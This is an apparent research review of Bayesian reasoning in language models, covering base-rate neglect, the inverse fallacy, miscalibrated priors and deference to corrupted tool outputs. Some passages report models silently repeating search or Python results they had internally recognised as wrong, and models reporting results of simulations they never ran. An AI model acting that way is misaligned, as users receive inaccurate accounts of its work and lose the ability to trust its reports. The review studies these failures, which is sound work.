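*DIAG* (2026), a paper on training models in mathematics, describes a wrong answer that is much easier to diagnose. Machine A makes 60% of a factory's items and machine B makes 40%. The defect rate is 5% for A and 3% for B. The paper's "student" model had to find the probability that a defective item came from A. Out of 1,000 items, A makes 30 defective ones and B makes 12, so the answer is 30 out of 42, or 71%.

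The student answered 5/8, or 62.5%. It compared the two defect rates but ignored how much each machine produces, which is complete base-rate neglect. The inverse fallacy would have produced 5%, the probability that an item from A is defective. The student then checked that 5/8 and 3/8 add up to one, which they had to, because it had divided both defect rates by their sum.

*DIAG* follows this with a harder version in which A makes only 1% of the items. Someone who ignores production will still say 62.5%, but the right answer is now 1.7%. This version exposes base-rate neglect well but the inverse fallacy poorly, because the inverse fallacy would still give 5%, which is only about three percentage points off. The original version exposes the inverse fallacy better, since 5% is far from 71%. The student's answer is one illustrative case and doesn't indicate how often models make this mistake.

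Araya (2025), in *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases*, examined models that write out their reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The problem was a children's puzzle about a card hidden in one of three books, one of which is next to a cat. The card is next to the cat 90% of the time. The cat lies 20% of the time when the card is next to it and 10% of the time when it isn't. The cat says the card is somewhere else.

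The cat is a detector for the card being somewhere other than the book next to the cat. The base rate is 10%, the sensitivity is 90% and the false-positive rate is 20%. If someone hides the card 100 times, the cat will say "not next to me" on 9 of the 10 occasions when the card is elsewhere and on 18 of the 90 when it is in the book next to the cat. The statement is true in only 9 of those 27 cases, so the best guess is the book next to the cat.

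The table shows the answer each error would produce for these problems, which include finding the probability that the HIV result is right and the probability that the cat is telling the truth.

| Problem | Right answer | Inverse | Likelihoods only | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV test | 50% | 100% | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Machine A makes 60% of items | 71% | 5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Machine A makes 1% of items | 1.7% | 5% | 62.5% | 2% |
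| Cat puzzle | 33% | 90% | 82% | 70% |

The cat puzzle separates the three errors reasonably well if the model has to give a probability. But Araya asked the model to name a book, and all three errors lead to the same wrong choice, that the card is away from the cat. Some models reached opposite conclusions, so at least some were wrong, but base rates may not have been the reason. The prompt gave every object's position as coordinates, and the model had to work out which book was closest to the cat. The prompt also ended by asking whether "book 3", the right answer, was correct, so a model that simply agreed with the user would have passed.

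A chain of thought could show which error a model made, because it includes what the model did with each number. Araya was more interested in whether the models would reason by counting cases, as a child might with coloured blocks. The models didn't count cases on their own, and did so inconsistently when told to. Araya calls this avoidance of counting a bias, even a "phobia". But counting helps people because they find probabilities confusing, and a model that applies Bayes' rule correctly in symbols has made no error.

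### Tests that measure something else

Several results that seem relevant to the inverse fallacy come from questions that couldn't have revealed it. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) asked twelve models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families sixteen questions, 100 times each. Newer and larger models gave more rational answers to the ten questions about beliefs, and newer large models were about 41 percentage points more likely than older ones to answer rationally.

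Only one of the ten questions is about base rates. The rest cover topics such as sample size, overconfidence and the gambler's fallacy. The base-rate question is the problem about engineers and lawyers that Kahneman and Tversky used. The model is given a description of Jack, a married man of 45 who likes carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles, and is told that it was drawn at random from 100 descriptions of engineers and lawyers. The number of engineers among the 100 is 70 in one version and 30 in the other. The model has to give the probability that Jack is an engineer.

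GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B answered rationally every time. Claude 3 Opus's answers matched the typical human pattern in 10% of runs and were neither rational nor typically human in the other 90%.

Bayes' rule determines only how the two answers should be related, because the question doesn't give the rates at which engineers and lawyers fit such a description. Going from 30 engineers to 70 multiplies the odds that the person is an engineer by about 5.4, so a model that answers 62% with 30 engineers should answer 90% with 70. Answers of 30% and 70% also satisfy the rule. They are reasonable if the description is uninformative, but a model could also produce them by copying the shares from the prompt.

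The prompt also gives no sensitivity for a model to repeat. A model could still commit the inverse fallacy by reporting how well Jack fits the image of an engineer, but it would then give the same answer in both versions, just as it would if it understood the question but ignored the base rate.

The format may have affected the results too. Bini and colleagues put both versions in a single prompt, which draws attention to the one number that changes. But they also required the models to give the probability before writing any explanation. Claude 3 Opus might have done better if it could have worked through the problem first.

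In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) tested a more recent reasoning model for different errors. They had GPT-5 play 553 participants from an earlier study and estimate the chances that Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win various states in the 2020 US election. They then checked whether its estimates were consistent. For example, Biden can't be more likely to win both Ohio and Missouri than to win Ohio. GPT-5 broke this rule in 18.8% of its judgments about such combinations, and the human participants broke it in 58.5% of theirs.

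GPT-5's estimates for the two candidates in a state almost always added up to 100%, while people's missed by an average of 25 points. GPT-5's totals don't show whether it commits the inverse fallacy, because it had no evidence with known error rates to invert. In the earlier study of intelligence analysts, totals that missed 100% in a particular way were a sign of the fallacy because the analysts were estimating probabilities after seeing such evidence. GPT-5 also had the advantage of access to its last seven answers. The six single-state questions came first, so it could get Trump's chances in Ohio by subtracting Biden's from 100.

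The experiment included questions about conditional probabilities, such as Biden's chance of winning Michigan if Trump wins Missouri. Comparing these with their reverses would directly test whether GPT-5 confuses the two, but the published analysis covers other rules. It shows that a reasoning model can break a basic rule of probability in almost a fifth of its judgments when it gives quick impressions with no numbers to calculate from. This is very different from a problem that states all the numbers, where the model can apply a formula.

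### Whether the models had seen the answers

Psychologists have published these problems for decades, usually with the solutions. A model trained on that literature might recite an answer without being able to work it out. If so, its success would be little evidence that it could correctly interpret results from a new detector with different error rates.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi report that Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz found GPT-3 did as well as people or better on psychological tasks, but much worse after small changes to the wording, probably because the originals were in its training data. In Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's own experiment, models generally did better on the classic version of a task than on the version that people find easier. GPT-4 named the Monty Hall problem, a famous puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors, in nine out of ten runs of the classic version and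 in no runs of the easier one.

No model named the HIV problem, and most models did better on the version with counts, although we would expect them to do worse if they were relying on familiar wording. This is weaker evidence against recitation than it seems, because a model can absorb a problem without ever naming it. The version with counts also came from a 2021 paper by Georg Bruckmaier and colleagues, so it may have been in the training data too. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi have a better argument, which is that models gave different answers to the same question from one run to the next, so any exposure to the problem in training wasn't enough to make them reliable.

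*Meaningless is better* (2024) reports that models do better in logical reasoning and statistical learning when words that tend to induce bias are replaced with hashes in the prompt. Familiar words can apparently mislead a model as well as help it. If models were succeeding by recognizing famous wording, disguising it should have made them do worse.

New problems would be better evidence. Araya's puzzle and the factory problem in *DIAG* are closer to being new, and at least one model failed each of them. But the puzzle had the complications described above, and the factory problem was given to a student model still in training, so neither result implies that a strong model would fail on unfamiliar wording.

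Changing the numbers in a famous problem could show whether a model's wrong answer comes from recitation or from a particular reasoning error. If the false-positive rate in Eddy's mammogram problem were 40% instead of 9.6%, the right answer would fall from 7.8% to 2%. A model that recited the published solution would still answer 7.8%, one that committed the inverse fallacy would answer 80%, and one that ignored the base rate would answer 67%. Current reasoning models would probably pass, since the calculation takes one line and they can solve far harder mathematical problems, but none of these studies tested them this way.

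## When the model must supply or apply the base rate

A textbook problem includes the base rate, both error rates, and a request for a probability. An agent that reads a server alert usually has none of these numbers, because tools rarely come with error rates and nobody has told the agent how often the server actually fails. The agent has to estimate the numbers or find them in its context. It also has to recognize, without being asked, that the situation calls for Bayes' rule.

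The odds form of Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the alarm by the likelihood ratio, and a model can get this wrong in three ways. It can have a wrong *prior*, which is the probability it gives the condition before it sees the evidence. It can have a wrong *likelihood*, which is its estimate of how often the alarm goes off with and without the condition. Or it can estimate both well and combine them badly, which is a wrong *combination*. The inverse fallacy is a wrong combination, because the model reports the sensitivity and ignores the other numbers. But a model that combines its numbers correctly can give the same answer if the numbers are wrong.

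### GPT-4 and 553 clinicians

*Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with 553 clinicians who had taken part in an earlier survey. Both estimated the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. Four cases described a patient, and a fifth was a basic statistical problem. The researchers ran GPT-4 100 times on each case in October 2023, so the results don't describe current models. The table gives the median answers.

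| Case | Before test: correct | GPT-4 | Clinicians | After positive: correct | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 72% | 80% | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 1% | 5% | 3–9% | 8% | 50% |
| Cardiac ischemia | 1–4% | 3% | 10% | 2–11% | 69% | 70% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–1% | 26% | 20% | 0–8% | 90% | 80% |
| Statistical problem | – | – | – | 2% | 2% | 95% |

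GPT-4 solved the statistical problem, which most of the clinicians got badly wrong. It could do the calculation, so its errors on the patient cases must have had another cause.

In the pneumonia case, GPT-4 and the clinicians both started with probabilities that were far too high, and both said 95% after a positive result. The correct ranges imply that a positive result multiplies the odds of pneumonia by about 2.6. A correct update from GPT-4's starting estimate of 72% would have given 87%, still well above the correct range. GPT-4 went further because it also overestimated the strength of the evidence, multiplying the odds by about seven.

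This doesn't look like the inverse fallacy. The correct ranges for positive and negative results fit a test with a sensitivity of about 77% and a false-positive rate of about 30%, so GPT-4 would have answered about 77% if it had repeated the sensitivity. It may have believed the sensitivity was 95%, but the survey asked only for the probability of disease.

The ischemia case is more suspicious. GPT-4's prior of 3% was right, but it put the probability after a positive result at 69%, when the correct figure was at most 11%. The error must therefore be in the likelihood or in how GPT-4 combined it with the prior. The correct ranges are compatible with a sensitivity of about 35% to 75%, so GPT-4 may have given the sensitivity as its answer. Or it may have thought that false positives were very rare. With a sensitivity of 69%, a false-positive rate of about 1% would justify its answer.

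In the breast cancer case, GPT-4's answer of 8% was in the correct range, but only because two errors cancelled out. Its prior was several times too high, and it then multiplied the odds by less than nine, when a positive result should have multiplied them by at least fifteen.

The infection case was worded to suggest a urinary tract infection, but the patient had bacteria in the urine without an infection. Some clinicians noticed this, while GPT-4 apparently assumed the diagnosis was correct. An alert titled "intrusion detected" could mislead an agent in the same way, by suggesting a high prior before the agent has considered how common intrusions are.

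GPT-4 did better with negative results, where its average error was smaller than the clinicians' in all five cases. Rodman and colleagues think this is probably because its answers varied less.

### Priors that change with the question

Other old models were worse at estimating priors. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) gave Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients and asked how likely each patient was to have sepsis, an arrhythmia or heart failure. The models' stated probabilities were barely better than chance at separating patients with a condition from those without it.

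Heart failure affected 11% of the patients, but Llama 3's estimates for it differed from the actual frequencies by 77 percentage points on average. When the researchers added each patient's sex to the prompt, the gap shrank to one point. A model with a stable estimate of how common heart failure is would not have changed its answers so much.

GPT-4o, another old model, gave a lower base rate when asked for it directly than when it had to supply one while estimating a probability. Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, described a graduate student called Adam who resembled a typical student of agricultural and veterinary science, a field with few graduate students. When they asked GPT-4o directly what share of graduate students were in that field, it estimated 2% to 4%. When it had to work out step by step how likely Adam was to be one of them,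 it used priors between 10% and 30%. If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10, a 3% prior becomes a 24% posterior, while a 20% prior becomes a 71% posterior.

Newer models also give inconsistent answers across conversations. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and checked whether the answers were consistent with each other. When each question had its own conversation, more than half of the sets of answers violated the basic probability rule being tested, for almost every combination of model and rule. When all the questions were in one conversation, the violation rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 10%. So a researcher who asks for a model's prior in a fresh conversation may not get the prior the model used.

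There is some evidence that priors are the main problem. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, showed models the results of flipping biased coins. The models broadly followed Bayes' rule as the flips accumulated, and most of their errors came from bad priors.

Ilanyan and Jain found more varied faults in poker. For *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, they collected 1,084 probability estimates from Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, in two-player games. The model gave "trash" hands a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%. They call this severe base-rate neglect, but a player has to work out the base rate of trash hands from the possible combinations of cards, so the model may have either given the base rate too little weight or had the wrong one.

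Llama's updates were also poor. Their size was almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence (a correlation of about 0.06), and they were three to six times too large. A bad prior can't explain these errors, so the model must have misjudged the evidence, combined it badly, or both.

### Likelihoods of exactly zero

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models, for every part of the calculation. In the scenario, a man and a woman work at a hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. Each model estimated the probability that the man was the doctor, then estimated it again after being told that one of the two had recently performed surgery. Each also estimated what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery.

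In 99% to 100% of trials, the models said that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. That estimate makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so whoever performed the surgery must be the doctor, whatever the prior. Human participants tended to allow that a few nurses perform surgery. The models answered in much the same way in a second scenario, about pilots and flight attendants talking to air traffic control.

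Zero is a reasonable approximation for nurses and surgery, but it would be dangerous for a detector. An agent that assumes a false-positive rate of zero will treat every alarm as certainly correct, however low the base rate is.

The order of the questions also affected the answers. When Claude estimated the percentages for doctors and nurses first, it then said in all 210 sessions that the person who performed surgery was certainly the doctor. When those questions came last, its median answer was 95%, which is more cautious but conflicts with its later estimate of zero for nurses. GPT-4o also showed a large order effect, and people showed a smaller one. An agent that reads an alert is usually in the second situation, since nobody asks it about false alarms before it decides what the alert means.

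*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes another experiment, which isolates the likelihood by holding everything else fixed. A model must judge which of two urns a coloured chip came from, given the prior, the colour of one chip, and a report about another chip from a simulated reporter. The reporter tells the truth 80% of the time, but the model doesn't know this. The researchers tell the model to use Bayes' rule, so if its answer changes when they describe the reporter differently, it must have assumed a different reliability. An agent has to make the same kind of guess when its tool has no published error rates.

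### When the prompt states the base rate

A model that is told the base rate still has to use it. Li and Rui tested this with three descriptions of a professor called Jason. One was uninformative, one was typical of a computer scientist and one was typical of a humanities scholar. Each prompt presented one of these as a random draw from descriptions of 100 professors in the two fields, and asked for the probability that Jason was a computer scientist. In some prompts, 75 of the professors were computer scientists, and in others 25 were. For each description, the odds should have been nine times as high with 75 computer scientists as with 25.

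When the description was uninformative, four of the six models came very close to this. When Jason resembled a typical computer scientist, all six fell far short. GPT-4o's estimate was 78% with the high base rate and 74% with the low one, so the higher base rate raised the odds by a factor of only 1.25. Kahneman and Tversky's participants ignored base rates even when the description was uninformative, so the models did better than people in that case.

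Three of these models had answered rationally every time on Bini and colleagues' similar question about engineers and lawyers, perhaps because that prompt contained both base rates. Li and Rui also found that asking a model to "compute" the probability, rather than "indicate" it, could be enough to make it apply Bayes' rule. The six models, all of them old, could apply the rule but didn't always do so without a hint.

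A model can also give a stated base rate too much weight. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open-weight models to judge whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Laubrock tested each model before and after *post-training*, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Some prompts said that 20% of the texts in the study were AI-written, and others said 80%. The change from 20% to 80% should raise the odds that any given text is AI-written 16-fold, from 1:4 to 4:1.

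Before post-training, the models reacted too weakly. On a logarithmic scale, they moved 6% to 51% of the correct distance, multiplying the odds by 1.2 to 4. After post-training, five of the six overreacted, moving 1.3 to 3.9 times the correct distance and multiplying the odds by about 39 to 56,000. The sixth, a version of OLMo 3 trained for reasoning, still moved too little.

This is the opposite of base-rate neglect, but the evidence has limits. Post-training made the models' odds more extreme in general, so the models reacted more strongly to both the texts and the base rate. When the prompt gave the human share first, the shift in one model fell by almost half on the logarithmic scale. The models were recent but small, with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Laubrock also read the odds from the probabilities of the next word, which gave the models no chance to reason.

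Intensive-care estimates seem to show the reverse problem. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) varied the prior risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours and left the clinical evidence unchanged. Raising the prior from 10% to 90% raised the final estimate by 26 percentage points on average. For drugs that support blood pressure, the increase was 24 points.

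If the evidence had been uninformative, the estimate should have risen by the full 80 points. A rise of only 26 is correct if the evidence typically multiplied or divided the odds by about 25. Some intensive-care patients are so clearly in trouble, or so clearly stable, that the evidence could be this strong. If it was weaker, the models gave the prior too little weight.

### Checking a model against its own numbers

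When nobody knows the correct probability, researchers can still check whether a model's numbers fit together. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, developed a measure for this, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. They take two competing possibilities, A and B, and a piece of evidence, and obtain the model's prior, likelihood and final probability in separate runs. They then compare two quantities:

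expected update = log [P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B)]

observed update = log [P(A | evidence) / P(B | evidence)] − log [P(A) / P(B)].

The expected update is the logarithm of the model's own likelihood ratio, and the observed update is the change in the logarithm of its odds. If the model follows Bayes' rule, the two are equal. The coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed updates, which Imran and colleagues calculated over 6,460 combinations of possibilities, evidence and earlier conversation.

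Larger models were more coherent. The coefficient was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion parameters. These are old models, and none of them had been post-trained.

A correlation doesn't show whether the updates are the right size. A model that always moved a third of the correct distance would still have a perfect correlation. Every model moved too little. Even in the Qwen model, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by ten multiplied them by only about three. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) explains that psychologists call this pattern *conservatism* and that it affects behaviour in the opposite way to base-rate neglect. The pattern alone doesn't show whether the prior gets too much weight or the evidence too little.

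It could also be an artefact. Imran and colleagues measured a model's degree of belief by the probability it assigned to a string of words, and found that models updated their beliefs less when the evidence was a less probable string. A sentence can be improbable because of its wording, even if the fact it describes is common.

The measure is also poorly suited to detecting the inverse fallacy. Suppose a model gives P(evidence | A) when asked for P(A | evidence), and does the same for B. Its final odds will equal its likelihood ratio, so the observed update will be wrong by the logarithm of the prior odds. If the model's prior odds are close to even, this error almost disappears and the model gets a nearly perfect score. A model that answered the right question but ignored its prior would have the same final odds, so the measure can't distinguish the two errors.

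Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) tested several ways for models to take in evidence. They measured how far each update departed from Bayes' rule, which they call the information processing gap. Some methods produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to rely on learned rules of thumb, which often led to better results on the task.

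Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' underlying beliefs about the world are wrong. If a model's prior or likelihood is wrong, an exact calculation carries the error into the answer, while a rough one may happen to offset it. For example, GPT-4's breast cancer estimate would have been worse if it had correctly applied the test's real strength to its inflated prior.

Current models that reason before answering seem largely able to combine a base rate with evidence, at least when asked for a probability. Filbry and colleagues invented eight classes of protein and gave models a prior for each class, a full description of how the experiments worked, and the results. Without reasoning, the better models often identified the most likely class but gave it the wrong probability. Recent open models came close to the exact answer when they reasoned first, and their remaining errors were mostly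 arithmetic.

Another version of the problem was too complicated to solve with a formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but did poorly without a way to run code. Models in this situation sometimes reported results from simulations they had never run. When Gemini could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and closely matched the correct answer.

*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) reports a similar result. In its game, a player presses buttons to find the one that shows red 90% of the time, while the others show red half the time. Extended reasoning made models much better at drawing conclusions from the results, and several matched or exceeded people. It improved their choice of buttons far less.

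In these experiments, models had to draw a conclusion from a manageable amount of evidence, but an agent may have to keep track of its beliefs through a long series of tool calls. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the coherence coefficient to models in strategic games and found that their updates became less Bayesian as the interactions went on. This happened both in the beliefs the models stated and in those the researchers read from their internal states.

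### Faults that could pass for the inverse fallacy

Suppose an agent runs Schnell's essay detector on a class where AI wrote 1% of the essays. The detector flags an essay, and the agent says the flag is 95% likely to be right. The correct figure is 16%. The agent's answer equals the detector's sensitivity, but the agent could have reached it in several ways.

| What the agent did | Its answer |
|---|---|
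| Assumed that AI wrote half the essays, then applied Bayes' rule correctly | 95% |
| Assumed a false-positive rate of 0.05% instead of 5%, then applied Bayes' rule correctly | 95% |
| Knew all three numbers but ignored the base rate | 95% |
| Reported the sensitivity as the predictive value | 95% |

Only the last of these is the inverse fallacy. The studies above include examples of the others, or errors close to them: GPT-4's inflated prior for pneumonia, the likelihoods of zero for nurses, and the estimates for Jason that barely changed with the base rate. Conservatism and the overuse of a stated base rate are less likely to be confused with the inverse fallacy because, when a condition is rare, they tend to make an agent trust an alarm too little, while the inverse fallacy usually makes it trust the alarm too much.

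Judging by resemblance is the hardest case to classify. When Li and Rui asked models how likely Adam was to be in a field, the estimates closely followed the models' ratings of how similar he was to its students. The models' estimates of the reverse, how likely a student in that field was to fit his description, also closely followed those ratings. A model that answers both questions by judging similarity has in effect confused the two conditional probabilities, even though the prompt stated no sensitivity for it to copy. But a model that understood the difference and ignored how many students each field has would give much the same answers.

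To find out which fault produced an answer, a researcher can ask the model for its prior and its estimates of the two error rates, then apply Bayes' rule to them. If the result matches the model's answer, the model combined its estimates correctly and one of them was wrong. If the answer matches the model's estimate of the sensitivity instead, the inverse fallacy is a much better explanation. The researcher should ask for the answer first, because Claude's answers changed when it had to estimate the likelihoods beforehand. Even then, the numbers a model gives afterwards may not be the ones it used.

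## Deference to search results and other tool returns

*Deference* means adopting a tool's output as the answer without weighing how likely it is to be right. An agent can defer to a detector without misreading any of its error rates. Suppose Schnell's detector, which has a sensitivity of 95%, flags an essay. An agent that commits the inverse fallacy mistakes that 95% for the probability that AI wrote the essay. A deferring agent reports that AI wrote it without considering any figures.

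If the detector caught only 40% of AI-written essays, an agent committing the inverse fallacy would doubt the flag, while a deferring agent would still accept it. At a sensitivity of 95%, both agents would accept the flag, so a study that records only whether an agent accepted a tool's output can't distinguish the fallacy from deference. But most of the tools studied below came with no stated error rates, so the agents had no figure to invert, and deference is the more natural explanation.

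### Corrupted searches, summaries and calculations

Yang and colleagues gave 14 models three tools and changed what the tools returned. In the search test, models looked up the answers to 418 factual questions on the web. Before the results arrived, another AI rewrote them to support a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. In the summary test, models asked a sub-agent to summarize papers and novels, and the researchers replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one. In the arithmetic test, models used Python to solve 300 problems. The researchers changed the output by between 1% and a factor of two, and reversed its sign half the time.

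The *adoption rate* is the share of a model's final answers that included the false content. The *override rate* is the same share, counting only questions the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives averages over the 14 models.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
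| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Python | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Without a search, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. When given the altered results, several answered Albert II, a monkey that reached space but never orbited. Stronger models did somewhat better. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the false answer 49% to 59% of the time and had override rates of 33% to 40%. These figures are rough, and the margin of error for Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 14% to 55%.

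The models didn't accept every wrong result. When the search results gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, adoption fell to 12.6%. Models adopted 56% of altered Python outputs with the right sign and 15% of those with the wrong sign. They adopted 13% of wrong sums but 57% of wrong logarithms, which are much harder to check in one's head. So they checked to some extent whether the content was plausible, even if they didn't consider how reliable the tool was.

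Parts of the set-up made the false answers hard to reject. The researchers removed the correct answer from every altered search result, so a model that searched again could never find it. In the arithmetic test, the prompt told models to use the tool. Six of the models adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers when they came from the tool, but only 1.8% when the same numbers came in the user's message. The two conditions also differed in other ways, such as whether the model had a tool at all, but the models were evidently able to reject these numbers. With search results, models adopted the false answers about as often from the user as from the tool.

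Other studies have found less deference, or have found models rejecting correct tool outputs. *ToolGate* (2026) examined an agent that answers questions about images. When the agent's answer was already right and a tool returned something wrong, the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). This agent could still look at the image, while Yang and colleagues' models could check a search result only against their memory. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) looked at mathematics problems that models got wrong. In every combination of four models and four datasets, at least 15% of the errors came from a model rejecting a correct tool output in favour of its own faulty reasoning.

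### Doubts that never reach the user

Yang and colleagues read the full reasoning available from two versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model, and found that both had often noticed a problem but adopted the false content anyway. In the Python runs where they adopted a wrong number, they had mentioned a conflict 88% and 96% of the time and had written down the correct answer 73% and 64% of the time. In the search runs where they adopted false content, they had mentioned a conflict 50% and 59% of the time, but had written down the correct answer only 18% and 29% of the time.

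A "conflict" could be as minor as a remark about rounding, so those percentages overstate how much the models questioned the tools' output. The correct answers are stronger evidence of deference, because a model that works out the right number and then reports the tool's number has detected the disagreement and deferred to the tool.

The models rarely warned the user about the false content when they repeated it. The two Qwen3 models gave a total of one warning in 1,401 search answers that contained it. Across all 14 models, 4.2% of such answers from search and Python included a warning. Muse Glimmer gave most of those warnings, and the rate without it was 1.5%.

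### What a reliability of 0.10 means

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a reliability label would make models more careful. This test is closer to the inverse fallacy because it gives the models a number to use or misuse. Each altered search result carried a label, and six models were told to "consider the stated reliability of each search result". With no label, the models adopted the false answer 75.4% of the time on average. The rate was 71.5% with a label of 0.10, 71.8% with 0.50, and 73.7% with 0.95. With the words "low" and "high", it was 70.3% and 74.9%.

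On questions where the models saw the false answer under both labels, raising the number from 0.10 to 0.95 raised adoption by 2.3 percentage points. This difference is statistically significant before correcting for the analysis's 154 comparisons, but not after (p = 0.247). Changing "low" to "high" raised adoption by 4.4 points, which is significant with or without the correction. When the prompt didn't tell models to consider the labels, none of the labels had a significant effect on average.

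The models seemed to trust a source with a reliability of 0.10 almost as much as one with 0.95, but nobody had told them that the number meant how often the source is right. A reliability of 0.10 could be the chance that this particular result is right, a rating of the website, or a score relative to other results. Each result already had a relevance score from the search engine, so the models may have read the new number as another score of that kind.

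The design also gave the models little use for the label, even if they understood it. All the results in a search had the same label, so it gave no reason to prefer one result over another, and none of the results contained the correct answer. A model should still give an answer with a 10% chance of being right if its own best guess is less likely to be right. The models had to give a short answer instead of a probability, so a model could have become much less confident without changing its answer.

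For these reasons, the experiment can't show that the models misread the label, but it is some evidence against the inverse fallacy. An agent that took the label for the probability that a result was right would have rejected results marked 0.10 whenever it knew the answer, so adoption should have fallen much more than it did. The models seem more likely to have neglected the number than misread it.

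A better test would explain the label, for example by saying that 10 of every 100 results with this label were correct. It would also mix labels within a search and ask for a probability. A direct test for the inverse fallacy would have to state the sensitivity and the false-positive rate separately. One result suggests that strong models would do well if the information were complete. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) spelled out how reliable a partner was and how bad each mistake would be, and GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at every stage in 314 of 324 scenarios.

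### Copying a graph neural network

An agent may also fail to check how reliable its tool is, even when it has a way to do so. To study this, Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, trained a graph neural network, a model that classifies items in a network partly by their connections, to sort research papers into 40 subjects using a citation network. They gave it as a tool to an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. The agent could also read each paper's title and the start of its abstract. The table groups the papers by how many of their neighbours in the network shared their subject.

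| Neighbours with the same subject | Tool's accuracy | Agent with the tool | Agent without it | Agent agrees with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 30% | 29% | 16% | 97.6% |
| 30% to 70% | 44% | 44% | 20% | 97.6% |
| 70% or more | 71% | 71% | 42% | 99.2% |

For papers in the top row, the agent almost always accepted the output of a tool that was wrong 70% of the time. It could make up to six calls for each paper, including one that returned an anomaly score. According to the tool description, a higher score meant the network was more likely to be wrong. In 83% of cases the agent made only one call, for the predicted subject, so it never saw the score. Wang and Vemuri don't establish that the score was useful for identifying errors, but the agent couldn't have judged that without looking at it.

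Accepting the tool's output was still much better than ignoring it, as the table shows. To argue that deference hurt accuracy, Wang and Vemuri compare the agent with a hypothetical selector that picks a correct answer for each paper if any of three agents found one: the agent with the neural network, one with no tool, and one that could look up the subjects of neighbouring papers. Where most neighbours shared a paper's subject, the selector would be right 93% of the time, compared with 71% for the agent with the neural network. But that agent didn't have the lookup tool, so it can't have lost those answers by deferring.

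Wang and Vemuri then built a realistic selector, which they call a gate. It used the lookup agent's answer when enough of a paper's neighbours shared one subject, and otherwise kept the neural network's. This raised accuracy from 71% to 83% in the bottom row of the table but lowered it from 44% to 41% in the middle row and from 29% to 18% in the top row. Overall accuracy fell from 48.1% to 47.5%. A version trained on four inputs, including the network's confidence score, reached 49.6%. If a purpose-built rule can barely detect the tool's errors, we can't expect an agent to do much better.

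The near-total agreement may not be typical either. The agent's instructions were to gather evidence with its tools before answering, and the Qwen2.5 models had at most 7 billion parameters. Agreement rose from about 60% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 97% for the 3-billion-parameter model, then barely changed at larger sizes. Two models from other developers, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B, agreed with the tool only 53% and 60% of the time. They were also less accurate than the tool, with 32% and 36% of their answers correct, compared with 49% for the tool on the same papers.

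### Search makes agents more confident

A tool can change how sure an agent is, as well as which answer it gives. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured Qwen2.5-3B's stated confidence on questions that it got wrong with and without tools. On one set of general-knowledge questions, its average confidence in these wrong answers was 87.9% with no tool, 90.1% when a prompt told it to use search, and 94.8% after training to use search. Python instead lowered its confidence in wrong answers to problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, from 96.8% with no tool to 91.5% with prompting and 86.8% after training.

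Xuan and colleagues suggest that feedback explains the difference. A faulty program often produces an error message, while a search engine returns pages for almost any query, whether or not they help, and the agent may treat the search itself as due diligence.

This explanation fits how likelihood ratios work. If a search is equally likely to return results whether the agent's answer is right or wrong, getting results has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the agent's confidence. The content of the pages may be good evidence, but the agent has to read them to find out. By contrast, an error message is more common when a program is wrong, so a run without one is at least weak evidence that the program is right.

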